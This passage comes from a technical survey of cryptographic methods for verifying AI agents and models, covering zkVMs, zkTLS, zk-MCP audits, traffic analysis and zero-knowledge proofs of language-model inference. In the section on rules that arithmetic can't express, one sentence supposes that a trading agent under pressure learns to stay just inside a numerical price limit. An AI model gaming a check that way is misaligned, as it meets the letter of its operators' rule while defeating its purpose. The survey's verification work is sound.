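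A real enclave raises another problem, because the attestation shows which program ran but not what data reached it. Amazon's Nitro enclaves have no network connection, so the prover would have to read the order through the untrusted host machine. Gopalakrishna proposes that the enclave open an encrypted connection to the order system through the host, which could then block the data but not read or change it. The details for identifying the order system must be part of the attested program, or the host could direct the enclave to a fake one. Gopalakrishna has specified this design but not built it. Until someone tests it on real hardware, a signature from the order system is the safer choice.

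### Auditing after the session with zk-MCP

Unlike the Proof Gateway, which checks one value before a call goes ahead, the zk-MCP system proposed by Jing and Qi (2025) in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* checks a whole conversation after it ends. Two agents exchange ordinary MCP messages, and each keeps a copy. An agent then proves to an outside auditor how many messages of each type it exchanged. zk-MCP is intended for billing and compliance, where the auditor should learn the totals but not the messages' contents.

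For each message, the circuit checks the format, compares the type with eight known types and requires exactly one match. It adds the match to a running count and computes a Poseidon hash of the message. The counts and hashes are public.

| | Proof Gateway | zk-MCP |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | A hidden value obeys a signed rule | Counts of message types, for messages with given hashes |
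| When the check happens | Before the call goes ahead | After the session |
| Who sees the content | The prover's side | Both agents, but not the auditor |
| Trusted setup | None | Yes |
| Reported cost | 6.2 ms to prove and 1.0 ms to check one range | Below 4.14% of communication costs |

As the table shows, zk-MCP hides nothing from the agent at the other end. It also can't stop a bad call, because the audit starts after the call is over. Its trusted setup depends on the circuit, and the circuit depends on the number of messages. Jing and Qi fixed that number at eight for their main tests, so a session with nine messages would need another circuit and another setup.

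The 4.14% figure is hard to interpret. In different places, Jing and Qi apply it to making the proof, to checking it and to the total overhead. They ran the tests with three language models on machines with eight-core AMD processors. The agents make the proofs after the session, so this should add little delay to the messages. But the proofs still take computation, and measuring the overhead as a percentage of the session's length makes the result depend mainly on how slowly the language model replies.

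Jing and Qi say that agents can prove how many tokens they used, but the circuit they describe counts messages, not tokens. It accepts only messages of at most 64 bytes in the form `{"type":"X"}`. A real MCP request for the weather in New York takes more than 110 bytes and gives its type in a field called `method`. Longer messages need a larger circuit, so the reported resource use is a poor guide to real sessions.

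The hashes also have a privacy flaw: they contain no random salt, so an auditor can test guesses about a message. This contradicts the paper's privacy theorem, under which an attacker who picks two messages can't tell which one a proof is about. The attacker can hash both messages and see which hash makes the proof verify.

A dishonest agent could also leave messages out, because the proof shows that the counts are right for the messages it covers, but not that it covers the whole session. If both agents submit their hashes, the auditor can find missing messages by comparing the two lists, unless the agents collude. For these reasons, zk-MCP is best read as a sketch of how auditing could work. Proving totals to an outsider is a sound idea, and a bill based on a hidden total could reuse the range proofs that the Gateway already runs.

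### Rules that arithmetic can't express

Range proofs show that a value is within a limit. Related proofs show that a value is on a list, or that it meets several conditions joined by "and" or "or". These proofs cover many company rules, such as a maximum payment to an approved supplier. They cannot check a rule like "this message is appropriate for the client", because no formula defines "appropriate".

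A numerical limit can sometimes replace a rule that requires judgement. For example, a firm that wants its agents to trade at fair prices could require each price to be within 2% of a published reference price. If the reference price is $100, the agent proves that the price minus 98 and 102 minus the price are both non-negative. The limit never fully captures the original rule, because a price within 2% could still be a bad deal, and an agent under pressure to trade will learn to stay just inside the limit.

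When a rule can't be checked numerically, a person or a second language model has to judge whether the value obeys it. Gopalakrishna's gateway can log the judgement's inputs and output, but it can't prove that the judgement was right. A firm can also prove that a particular judge model ran, though this takes much more computation.

### What an observer still learns

Each answer from the gateway reveals one bit about the hidden value. If an agent could test a $7.35 million order against any cap, it would learn that the amount is below $10 million, above $5 million, below $7.5 million, and so on. Thirty tests would be enough to find the amount to the cent. Signed rules limit this because an agent can't invent new caps, but a firm with many similar caps should also limit how many of them an agent can test on one order.

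The gateway also sees which rule each agent invoked and when, and an outsider watching the network may be able to infer some of this. Gopalakrishna warns that a burst of cap checks reveals that a firm is trading, even if every amount stays hidden. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the size and timing of messages visible.

Two studies of agents' encrypted traffic suggest that the leak is serious. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the traffic between users and 50 agents. It identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). They then guessed each user's occupation from the agents that person used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group out of twelve was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time,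 compared with about 25% by chance.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier given a team's encrypted traffic with its language model identified the task correctly in up to 90.7% of cases. Given only one agent's traffic, it was correct in 66.5% of cases when the agents talked to each other directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

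The conditions behind these numbers favoured the attacker. All the agents in the second study ran the same small model on a local server, and the attacker knew the ten possible tasks in advance. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on one way of coordinating the agents and tested on the other. Neither study included traffic with zero-knowledge proofs. Still, a cap check has a fixed size and comes at a fixed point in each order, so it would probably make a trading agent easier to recognise.

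Padding every message to the same size would give only limited protection. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about sizes, the timing and order of the traffic still revealed the task in 54% to 59% of cases, against 10% by chance. Hiding the timing means sending checks at a steady rate, whether or not there is an order to check. At 11.5 ms per proof, one check a second would take little more than 1% of a processor core. The main drawback is that an order might have to wait up to a second to be checked, which is negligible for a purchasing agent but could be too long for a trading one.

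## Proving where a tool's output came from

A range proof can show that a price is below a limit, but not that the price is genuine. Suppose a purchasing agent calls a tool to find the cheapest laptop. The tool downloads a 10 KB price list from a supplier's server, removes out-of-stock models and returns the lowest price, $799. This answer depends on the program that filtered the list and on the server that sent it. A zkVM can prove that a stated program did the filtering, and zkTLS can prove that a stated server sent the list.

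### How a zkVM proves that a program ran

RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving*, part of the documentation for one of the main zkVMs, explains how the software gets from a run of a program to a short proof. For the price filter, the full procedure is:

1. **Compile.** The developer compiles the filter into a binary for RISC-V, a simple set of processor instructions.
2. **Commit.** The developer loads the binary into the zkVM's memory and hashes that memory before anything runs. The hash, called the image ID, identifies the program.
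3. **Execute.** The prover runs the binary on the price list and records the processor's state after every step. The program writes its public results to a journal, in this case the $799 and a hash of the list.
4. **Prove each step.** The zkVM cuts the record into segments and makes a hash-based proof for each. The circuit checks every step against its instruction. After an addition, for example, one register must hold the sum of two others.
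5. **Compress.** The prover merges the segment proofs in pairs. Each merged proof shows that two earlier proofs were valid, and the merging continues until one proof of about 200 KB is left. An optional last step shrinks it to a Groth16 proof.
6. **Verify.** The checker tests the proof against the journal and the image ID it expects.

According to Anoma's *RISC Zero proving system*, a longer program split into segments takes more time to prove but no more memory, and the final proof stays the same size.

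An image ID is a string of digits, so the checker needs to know which source code it belongs to. RISC Zero recommends compiling the source and comparing the resulting ID, which works if the checker uses the same compiler and library versions. If the source is secret, an auditor has to make the comparison instead. Every bug fix produces a new ID that someone must approve.

The proof can hide the price list from the checker, but not from whoever makes the proof. A company that sends the job to a cloud prover therefore shows its data to the cloud provider. RISC Zero warns that unmerged segment proofs show roughly how long the program ran, which could reveal the length of the list. The merged proof doesn't reveal this. RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* also lists a "fake receipt" format, which contains no proof. Developers use it for quick tests, and a checker in live use must reject it.

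### Speed, memory and proof size

Proving time depends mostly on how many processor cycles the program takes, roughly the number of instructions it executes. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) measured 58 programs, from numerical routines to blockchain software. The median proving time was 3.8 seconds with RISC Zero 1.2.3 and 1.9 seconds with SP1 4.1.1, a competing zkVM from Succinct. The slowest program took 2,071 seconds with RISC Zero and 206 seconds with SP1, so the median is a poor predictor of proving time for any particular tool.

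*Benchmarks Report* (2026) compared 15 proof systems, seven of them zkVMs, on an Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. The table combines some of its results with Succinct's own figures for Ethereum, a blockchain that groups transactions into blocks.

| Task | zkVM and hardware | Time to prove | Memory | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check one digital signature | Miden, Apple M1 | 0.35 s | 36 MB | 64 KB |
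| Hash 2,048 bytes with SHA-256 | Miden, Apple M1 | 35.6 s | 11.1 GB | 130 KB |
| Hash 2,048 bytes with SHA-256 | Ligetron, Apple M1 | about 5 s | 140 MB | 7.2 MB |
| One Ethereum block | SP1 Hypercube, GPU cluster | 10.8 s | not reported | 1 MB |

Miden checks signatures quickly because its instruction set includes the necessary curve arithmetic. A short hash, which had no such shortcut, took a hundred times as long. A developer should therefore find out which operations a zkVM accelerates before choosing it. RISC Zero accelerates SHA-256. Its proofs were 218 KB and took about 12.5 milliseconds to check, whatever the task. The report also found that 7 of the 15 systems don't hide the witness.

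The Ethereum result shows how much extra hardware can speed up proving. According to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, a block takes more than 600 million cycles. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* gives an average proving time of 10.3 seconds, with 93% of blocks proved in under 12. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that the company reached its real-time target with only 16 GPUs. If blocks still took about 600 million cycles, each GPU would have proved around 3 million cycles a second. These blocks make heavy use of accelerated operations, so the rate may be lower for an ordinary program.

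Newer software helps too, though it's hard to say how much. *PP-Mark* (2026), a paper on a system for watermarking AI-generated images, compares SP1 version 5 with version 6.3.1. The proof shrank from 40.7 MB to 2.8 MB, and the time fell from 48.6 seconds to a projected 17. But the developers had also rewritten their own program between versions, so the paper warns against crediting SP1 with the whole gain.

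### The price filter from cycles to cents

A developer can measure a program's cycles before proving anything. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* describes a function that reports the count from inside the program, and Succinct offers a test run that does the same for SP1. For a rough budget, assume that reading and filtering JSON takes 100 cycles per byte:

- Filtering a list of 10,000 bytes takes 1,000,000 cycles.
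- Hashing the list takes 157 blocks of SHA-256. At the 68 cycles per block that RISC Zero quotes for its accelerator, that is about 10,700 cycles.
- The total is about 1.01 million cycles.

Eco reports that RISC Zero's cloud service proved about a million cycles a second in early 2026, so proving the filter's run would take about one second. An ordinary 3 GHz processor would run the filter in about a third of a millisecond, so proving would take roughly 3,000 times as long as running it.

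GPU rental prices vary. Ethproofs, which tracks the cost of proving Ethereum blocks, uses the median worldwide hourly price of an RTX 5090 GPU and updates it every quarter. If one of these GPUs costs $1 an hour and proves a million cycles a second, a proof of the filter costs about $0.0003, or 28 cents for a thousand calls.

Small jobs also have fixed overhead. Even the quickest of the 58 programs took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to prove, and merging the segments adds more time. If the whole job took ten seconds of GPU time, a thousand calls would cost less than $3, so for a small tool the delay matters more than the money.

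### Why a TLS session convinces only its client

When the tool connects to the supplier's server, the server signs part of the opening exchange, or handshake, with the private key that matches its certificate. This proves to the tool that it has reached the right server. Both sides then derive the same session keys, which they use to encrypt the data and to compute a tag for each piece. The tag lets the receiver detect any change made in transit.

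The tool can rely on a valid tag to authenticate a reply, but nobody else can, because the tool could have written the reply itself. Its operator could change $799 to $599, encrypt the altered list with the session keys and compute a new, equally valid tag. *Proxying Is Enough*, a blog post by the zkTLS software company Reclaim Protocol, concludes that a third party must take part in the session. There are two main ways to do this.

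The prover and the verifier can act together as one client, each holding a share of the session keys. They carry out the handshake and encrypt the request using multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. To the server, they look like an ordinary client. The prover doesn't have the full keys when the reply arrives, so it can't compute an authentication tag for a forged version. In TLSNotary, an open-source implementation, the prover can wait to decrypt the reply until the whole exchange is recorded.

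The verifier can act as a proxy, connecting to the server, relaying encrypted traffic between it and the prover, and keeping a copy. The prover holds the full keys, as in a normal session, but the verifier can't read the traffic. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains that the prover afterwards gives a zero-knowledge proof that it derived the session keys correctly from the handshake's secret and that these keys decrypt the handshake's closing messages to the right values. Finally, the verifier checks that the tags on the recorded data match the same keys.

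The proxy design is weaker against an attacker on the network. The prover knows the keys, so an accomplice who controls the connection between the verifier and the server could replace the server's reply with one the prover encrypted. The design therefore assumes that nobody can hijack that connection. The shared-key design doesn't need this assumption, and the verifier doesn't have to learn which server the prover contacted.

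In both designs, a customer who runs the verifier needs no one else to confirm where the output came from. Other people have to rely on a statement signed by the verifier, which is often called a notary in this role. A notary that colluded with the prover could sign a statement about a session that never happened. Splitting the notary's job between several organisations would make collusion harder.

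The choice may depend on practical limits. Many websites block visitors from data centres, so a proxy hosted in one may be unable to connect. Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* found that none of the best-known protocols explicitly offered secure support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the standard. Brave designed its own protocol, DiStefano, to provide that support. In May 2026, PSE, the Ethereum research group behind TLSNotary, listed its work on TLS 1.3 as paused. For now, TLSNotary therefore cannot be used with servers that refuse older versions.

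### Time and bandwidth

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) measured both designs on a 16-core AMD Ryzen desktop processor with simulated networks. Each session had a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply.

| Connection | Shared keys | Proxy | Shared keys, in a browser | Proxy, in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable (20 Mbps) | 14.5 s | 1.6 s | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G (30 Mbps) | 10.4 s | 1.6 s | 11.4 s | 1.9 s |
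| Fibre (100 Mbps) | 3.6 s | 1.0 s | 4.8 s | 1.4 s |

With shared keys, the prover has to upload about 30 MB before the session begins, and this amount hardly depends on the length of the reply. On a 5 Mbps line, the session took about 52 seconds, compared with 4 seconds through a proxy. Distance also slows the session, because the shared-key handshake needs about 40 rounds of messages between prover and verifier. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, the session took 13.3 seconds with shared keys and 6.2 seconds through a proxy.

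A longer reply adds relatively little time. At 100 Mbps, each extra kilobyte took about 24 milliseconds with shared keys and 30 through a proxy. In a separate test on a simulated cable line with a slower processor, each extra kilobyte took about 58 milliseconds in both designs. On that line, the supplier's 10 KB list would take around 15 seconds in total with shared keys and 2 seconds through a proxy.

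The server may close the connection if a session takes too long, so TLSNotary (2025) does as much of the work as possible before the connection opens. Better software has made the shared-key design faster, but only gradually. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports gains of 8% to 16% over the previous release, and the upload is still the bottleneck on a home connection.

### Hiding part of the exchange

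The tool's request to the supplier contains an API key, which acts as a password for the service, so the operator won't want to show that key to anyone. zkTLS lets the prover choose which bytes to reveal. The prover proves in zero knowledge that those bytes are part of what the recorded ciphertext decrypts to, without revealing the session key or the other bytes.

When the whole reply can be public, TLSNotary skips most of this work. *The full-reveal fast path* (TLSNotary, 2026) explains that the prover gives the verifier the key for that direction of traffic, and the verifier decrypts the reply itself. The prover can't hand over a false key, because it still has to prove that the key came from the handshake. With the fast path, a proxy session on the cable line took about 1.6 seconds whether the reply was 1 KB or 51 KB. Hiding a single byte of the 51 KB reply raised the time to 4.6 seconds.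 The fast path applies to the request and the reply separately, so the operator can hide the API key in the request and still use the fast path for the price list.

Revealing only a few bytes of the reply can mislead the verifier. Suppose the list contains both a retail price and a lower price for dealers. A prover who reveals only the number 599 could pass off the dealer price as the retail one. *DECO* (2019), an early zkTLS design, calls this a context-integrity attack and counters it by parsing the reply in two stages. A simpler precaution is for the verifier to require the field's name and the product entry around it as well.

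A zkVM can give a stronger guarantee. The notary signs a commitment to the full reply, and the filter program checks the signature and the commitment before it reads the list. The proof then shows that $799 is the lowest price in a list from the supplier's server, without revealing the list. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses zkTLS and zkVM proofs to tie tool results into a proof of a whole agent run.

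### zkTLS for an agent's calls

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) applied the shared-key design to agents that rent their model from a provider. They wanted to stop the agent's host, the company that runs its software, from making up the model's answers. They compared direct calls with calls checked through a notary and calls checked through a proxy protected by hardware attestation. Each call had a 500-byte prompt and a 1 KB answer.

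| Model | Direct call | Attested proxy | Notary, message 1 | Notary, message 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

These times are much shorter than TLSNotary's because the agent and the notary were in data centres, with links of about 5 gigabits a second and a round trip of about 5 milliseconds. Calls get slower as the conversation grows because the agent resends all of it with each message. By message 32, the notary added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for every model, so the delay depends on the length of the text, not the model's size. Delays should be similar for newer models.

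Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times the direct call. That holds for a whole session with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose 32 messages took about 2.4 times as long as direct calls. But at message 32, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call, and Ministral 3B took close to eight times as long. Summarising the older part of the conversation would shorten the text.

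They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that uses both methods. It fetches public market prices through the attested proxy, which is faster but has access to the data in plain text. It calls the model through the notary because those calls contain an API key and possibly a secret prompt. A decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the model calls also went through the attested proxy.

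The host can still choose which results to show. It could ask the model for a trading decision five times and publish only the answer it likes, with a valid proof. It could also present last week's answer as today's, since the design has no protection against reuse. A checker can prevent both by sending a one-time number that must appear in the request and accepting only one answer for each number.

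### False inputs and dishonest servers

A zkVM has no network connection, so all outside data reaches the program through the prover's machine. Sigma Prime, a security auditing firm, advises developers in its guide *SP1 and zkVMs* to treat all of this data as untrusted. If the operator gives the price filter an invented list, the filter will correctly find the lowest invented price, and the proof will pass. Range proofs also don't show where a value came from. Range checks inside the program catch absurd values, but a plausible false value will pass unless the program also checks a signature from the source.

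zkTLS moves the trust to the server. It proves that the supplier's server sent the price of $799, not that the supplier will sell at that price. Anyone can register a domain and get a certificate for it, so the checker should name the domain in advance and have a reason to trust its owner. Even an honest server may send back text that the user wrote. If a search page repeats the query, a prover can search for "laptop $599" and then reveal only that part of the page. The checker therefore has to know which parts of a reply the server itself wrote.

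A provider that keeps its code secret could in principle run a zkVM and publish only the image ID, but Grigor and colleagues point out that it would have to change the systems that serve its customers and pay for proofs whose cost grows with the computation. A customer can use zkTLS without the provider's help, but it shows only which server replied, not how the server computed the reply.

### Tools that use randomness or change over time

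A program in a zkVM has no source of randomness of its own, so a tool that makes random choices has to take a seed as input. For example, a tool might pick five of a company's 100 suppliers for an inspection. An operator who chooses the seed can run the program thousands of times in a few seconds, find a seed that picks five friendly suppliers, and make a proof for that run alone. To prevent this, the operator should first commit to the list of suppliers. The checker then sends a random number, and the program uses it as the seed.

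Tools that read and change a database need a commitment to its contents, such as a Merkle root. For each sale, a shop's stock tool could prove that it started from one root, removed one laptop, and arrived at a new root. But if only one laptop is left, a dishonest shop could run the sale twice from the same starting root and give both buyers a valid proof for the same laptop. Neither buyer could tell from their proof that the other one exists. To prevent this, someone outside the shop has to record the current root and accept only a sale that starts from it.

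The same goes for outdated data. A verifier that took part in a zkTLS session knows when the supplier sent its price list, but someone who receives the proof a month later needs the notary to have signed the time as well.

### Binding an agent's identity to its program

If an agent proves who it is with a signing key, a thief who steals the key can run a different program under the agent's name. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose using the program itself as the identity. Their system, BAID, combines a zkVM commitment to the agent's program with a hash of its configuration, its owner's identifier and a name, and records the result on a blockchain. The agent then proves the following in sequence:

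1. The owner is present. The program compares a new face scan with a stored one, each reduced to 128 numbers, and requires the similarity to exceed a threshold.
2. The configuration matches the hash on the blockchain.
3. The committed program handled each turn of the conversation correctly, including its tool calls.

Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can skip or reorder a turn. Lin and colleagues timed the system with RISC Zero 1.0 on an Apple M1:

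| Step | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The three-turn conversation took 162 seconds to prove, although the programs ran for only 73 milliseconds. The measured time per turn is about 40 seconds, while Zhou cites about 120 seconds per interaction for this approach. A 40-second delay would suit a login or a large payment better than a conversation.

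The paper's appendix gives a constant proof size of 150 to 250 KB, but the measured proofs grow by about 250 KB with every step, so a proof would be around 25 MB after 100 turns. The likely cause is that the tests used RISC Zero's unmerged format. Merging should reduce the proof to about 200 KB, but it would increase proving time.

A more serious problem with BAID is that the owner of the agent's machine can forge the data that goes into the proofs. To show that a model's answer came from the provider's server, the machine records the TLS session and gives the recording and session keys to the zkVM, where a program checks the certificate, keys and tags. No outside verifier takes part in the session, so the owner can complete a real handshake, write a false answer, and encrypt it with the real keys, and all the checks would pass. Forging an answer takes only the keys the client already has,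 although Lin and colleagues claim it would require breaking TLS. A notary or a proxy would fix this.

The face comparison has a similar weakness. The camera and the software that turns a face into numbers are outside the zkVM. Someone who controls the machine could submit a copy of the stored scan as the new one, and it would match perfectly.

The chain of proofs also doesn't stop an operator from returning to turn 2 and continuing differently. Both versions of turn 3 would have valid proofs, like the two sales of one laptop.

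The identity also doesn't cover an agent's tools. As in Zhou's example of the added web browser, a new tool leaves the program commitment unchanged, so an agent that could only read prices yesterday may be able to spend money today under the same identity. Similarly, if the committed program runs scripts it receives as data, the commitment doesn't cover those scripts.

BAID could close this gap by adding a manifest hash, like the one in Zhou's certificates, to the configuration it already records on the blockchain. If the committed program also compared each tool with the manifest before calling it, the zkVM's proof would cover that check. A compromised host could then no longer get a valid proof by submitting an old tool list, as it could with Zhou's certificates. Each new tool would need a blockchain update, which in BAID takes about 129,000 gas (Ethereum's unit of computation), or a quarter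 of what registering an agent takes. The manifest would still not cover the code of a tool on someone else's server.

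## Proving that a stated language model produced an answer

zkTLS can prove that a reply came from a model provider's server, but not which model the server ran. A zkVM could prove that in principle, because a language model is a program. But a model with 32 billion parameters does roughly 32 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. At a million cycles a second and one multiplication per cycle, proving a single token would take about nine hours. Systems built for language models are much faster because they prove each matrix multiplication as one statement instead of checking it instruction by instruction.

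### From the model to the proof

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system of this kind from the company MoonMath.ai. The procedure, which is similar in most such systems, has six steps:

1. **Convert.** The provider turns the model's weights and all its calculations into whole-number arithmetic.
2. **Commit.** The provider publishes a commitment to the integer weights, once per model.
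3. **Run.** The prover runs the integer model and keeps or recomputes the intermediate values.
4. **Encode.** The prover writes each layer as equations and table lookups.
5. **Prove.** Starting from the output, the prover reduces the claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it. At the end, only claims about the prompt and the committed weights are left.
6. **Verify.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

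A model writes its reply one token at a time. Once the reply is complete, the prover can feed the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass and prove which token the model would have chosen at each position. Published proving speeds therefore usually count prompt tokens as well as reply tokens.

For step 6, the customer shouldn't get the commitment from the server they suspect. If the model is open, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. If it is closed, the customer must trust the provider about which product the commitment belongs to. The customer also needs the full prompt, including any system prompt the provider added, because a hidden prefix changes the statement being proved.

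### Converting the model to integers

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Integer sums are the same in any order, so the proof has only one correct result to establish.

Suppose a weight of 0.37 multiplies an input of 2.6. The converter stores the weight as 47, in units of 1/128, and the input as 83, in units of 1/32. Their product is 3,901, in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.952, which is 1% below the exact answer of 0.962. Sable stores weights and inputs as integers from −127 to 127 and rounds only after adding up all the products in a row.

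Proof systems take remainders after division by a prime, which could let a prover cheat. Modulo 23, for example, 25 and 2 are the same, so a prover could claim that 5 × 5 = 2. The designer has to show that no value in the model can get large enough to wrap around. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. The longest sum in a layer of Qwen2.5-32B, the open model in the main tests, has 27,648 products of at most 127² each, so it totals at most about 446 million, which is below the prime. Older systems use primes of around 250 binary digits, which leave plenty of room but make every operation slower.

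### Checking a matrix multiplication with sumcheck

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Take a small example, in which $A$ holds the inputs to a layer, $B$ the weights and $C$ the output:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier wants to check $C$ without doing the multiplication. Rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, but a straight line through two rows also defines a "row 3": take −2 times row 0 plus 3 times row 1. In general, row $r$ is $(1-r)$ times row 0 plus $r$ times row 1. The check, called sumcheck, then goes like this:

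1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say row 3 and column 2, and works out that entry of $C$. It is 121.
2. Row 3 of $A$ is (7, 8) and column 2 of $B$ is (7, 9). If $C$ is right, then 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121, which it does. The prover has to show this without making the verifier add up the products.
3. The prover draws a line through 7 and 8, which is $7+z$, and another through 7 and 9, which is $7+2z$. It sends their product, $g(z) = 49 + 21z + 2z^2$.
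4. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121$.
5. The verifier picks a random $z$, say 5, and computes $g(5) = 204$. The two lines should pass through 12 and 17 at that point, and 12 × 17 is indeed 204.

The claim about the whole of $C$ is now a claim about one number from $A$ and one from $B$. The prover shows that the 17 is correct by opening the commitment to the weights. That the 12 is correct becomes the claim to prove about the previous layer.

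Suppose a cheating prover changes the 50 in $C$ to 51. The entry at row 3 and column 2 becomes 127, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as $52 + 21z + 2z^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. At $z = 5$ this gives 207 instead of 204, so the check fails. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at two points at most, so the cheat works only if the verifier picks one of those points. In Sable, a hash picks the random numbers from a set of about $2^{124}$, as in the non-interactive version of Schnorr's protocol.

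Longer rows take more rounds. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which the prover sends one small polynomial per round and each random number removes one variable from the sum. A row of 4,096 numbers needs twelve rounds.

The prover must multiply the matrices to run the model anyway, and sumcheck adds little work to that. Multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix takes $mkn$ multiplications, while combining the rows of the first and the columns of the second takes about $mk + kn$. For 4,096 tokens and one of the large matrices in Qwen2.5-32B (5,120 by 27,648), the model needs 580 billion multiplications and the main part of the proof needs 163 million, about 3,600 times fewer. Each multiplication in the proof takes longer because the random numbers are large, but the proof still adds considerably less work than the matrix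 multiplication itself.

### Lookup tables and memory

Between matrix multiplications, a model performs operations that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. The model also normalises its values and applies a non-linear function to them, and the integer version rounds after almost every step.

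For these steps, the prover uses a table that lists each permitted input with its output, and proves that every pair it used is in the table. To do this, it first merges each pair into a single number using a random multiplier. Suppose the table then contains 2, 5 and 6, and the model looked up 2, 2 and 5. The prover commits to how often it used each entry, and the verifier picks a random number, say 10. The check is

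$$\frac{1}{10-2}+\frac{1}{10-2}+\frac{1}{10-5}=\frac{2}{10-2}+\frac{1}{10-5}.$$

The left side has one fraction per lookup. The right side has one per table entry in use, with the number of times that entry was looked up as the numerator. Both sides equal 0.45. If the model had used a 3, the left side would contain a fraction that the right side could match only by chance. The prime also causes a problem here, because if a false value is repeated as many times as the prime, its fractions add up to zero. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion.

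To compute softmax, Sable takes each score's distance from the highest score and looks up the exponential in a table, which gives a whole number from 0 to 1,024. It uses a second table for the division. *NanoZK* (2026) uses tables with 16-bit inputs for softmax and other non-linear steps, and reports a change in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of less than 0.0001.

The lookups take a lot of computation because there are so many of them. Solberg counts 108 billion in a proof of 4,096 tokens, or about 1.7 billion for each of the model's 64 layers, and the prover also has to commit to the values involved. Attention, the step in which each token draws on the ones before it, needs a softmax value for every pair of tokens. A text four times as long has about sixteen times as many pairs, and at 16,384 tokens attention is around half of the work.

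Storing all these intermediate values for 16,384 tokens would also take several terabytes of memory, far more than a GPU holds, so Sable keeps only the values between layers and recomputes the rest when it needs them. In Solberg's measurements, the large lookup rounds ran at 83% to 88% of the GPU's maximum memory speed, so faster arithmetic would barely help there. On ordinary processors, Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT, an earlier system, stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because the threads were waiting for memory. zkGPT's memory use rose from 240.5 GB for 64 tokens to 532.4 GB for 256.

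### Earlier systems

zkLLM, from 2024, was the first of these systems to reach models of a useful size. According to Solberg, its largest reported test was Llama-2-13B with 2,048 tokens, which took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, after 986 seconds to commit to the weights. It hides the weights.

zkGPT (2025) was built for much smaller models. Its developers reported 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on a 16-core processor. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens on a 192-core machine, where GPT-2 itself needed only 0.095 seconds. Proving therefore took about 1,600 times as long as running the model. The original paper doesn't give the number of tokens, according to Solberg, which may explain why a bigger machine appears to be slower.

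Later systems split the model into pieces. In zkComposer, each piece is a group of neighbouring layers with its own proof. The prover first commits to the values at every boundary, and the proofs on both sides of a boundary use the same commitment, which ensures that the values leaving one piece are the values entering the next. Random masks keep those values hidden. The prover can then prove all the pieces at once, which was up to 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT on GPT-2. Splitting the text as well as the layers raised the maximum speedup to 6.84 times. A prover with limited memory can instead prove the pieces one after another, which used up to 8.1 times less memory.

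*NanoZK* also proves a model layer by layer. Its proofs total about 83 KB for a 12-layer model, which is very small for this field. When there isn't time to prove every layer, the system chooses which ones to prove using a statistical measure of each layer's influence. This is a sensible way to use limited proving time, but the layers without a proof remain unchecked.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) covers complete inference for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Its abstract gives speeds in tokens per minute but not the hardware used, so the speeds are of little use for budgeting.

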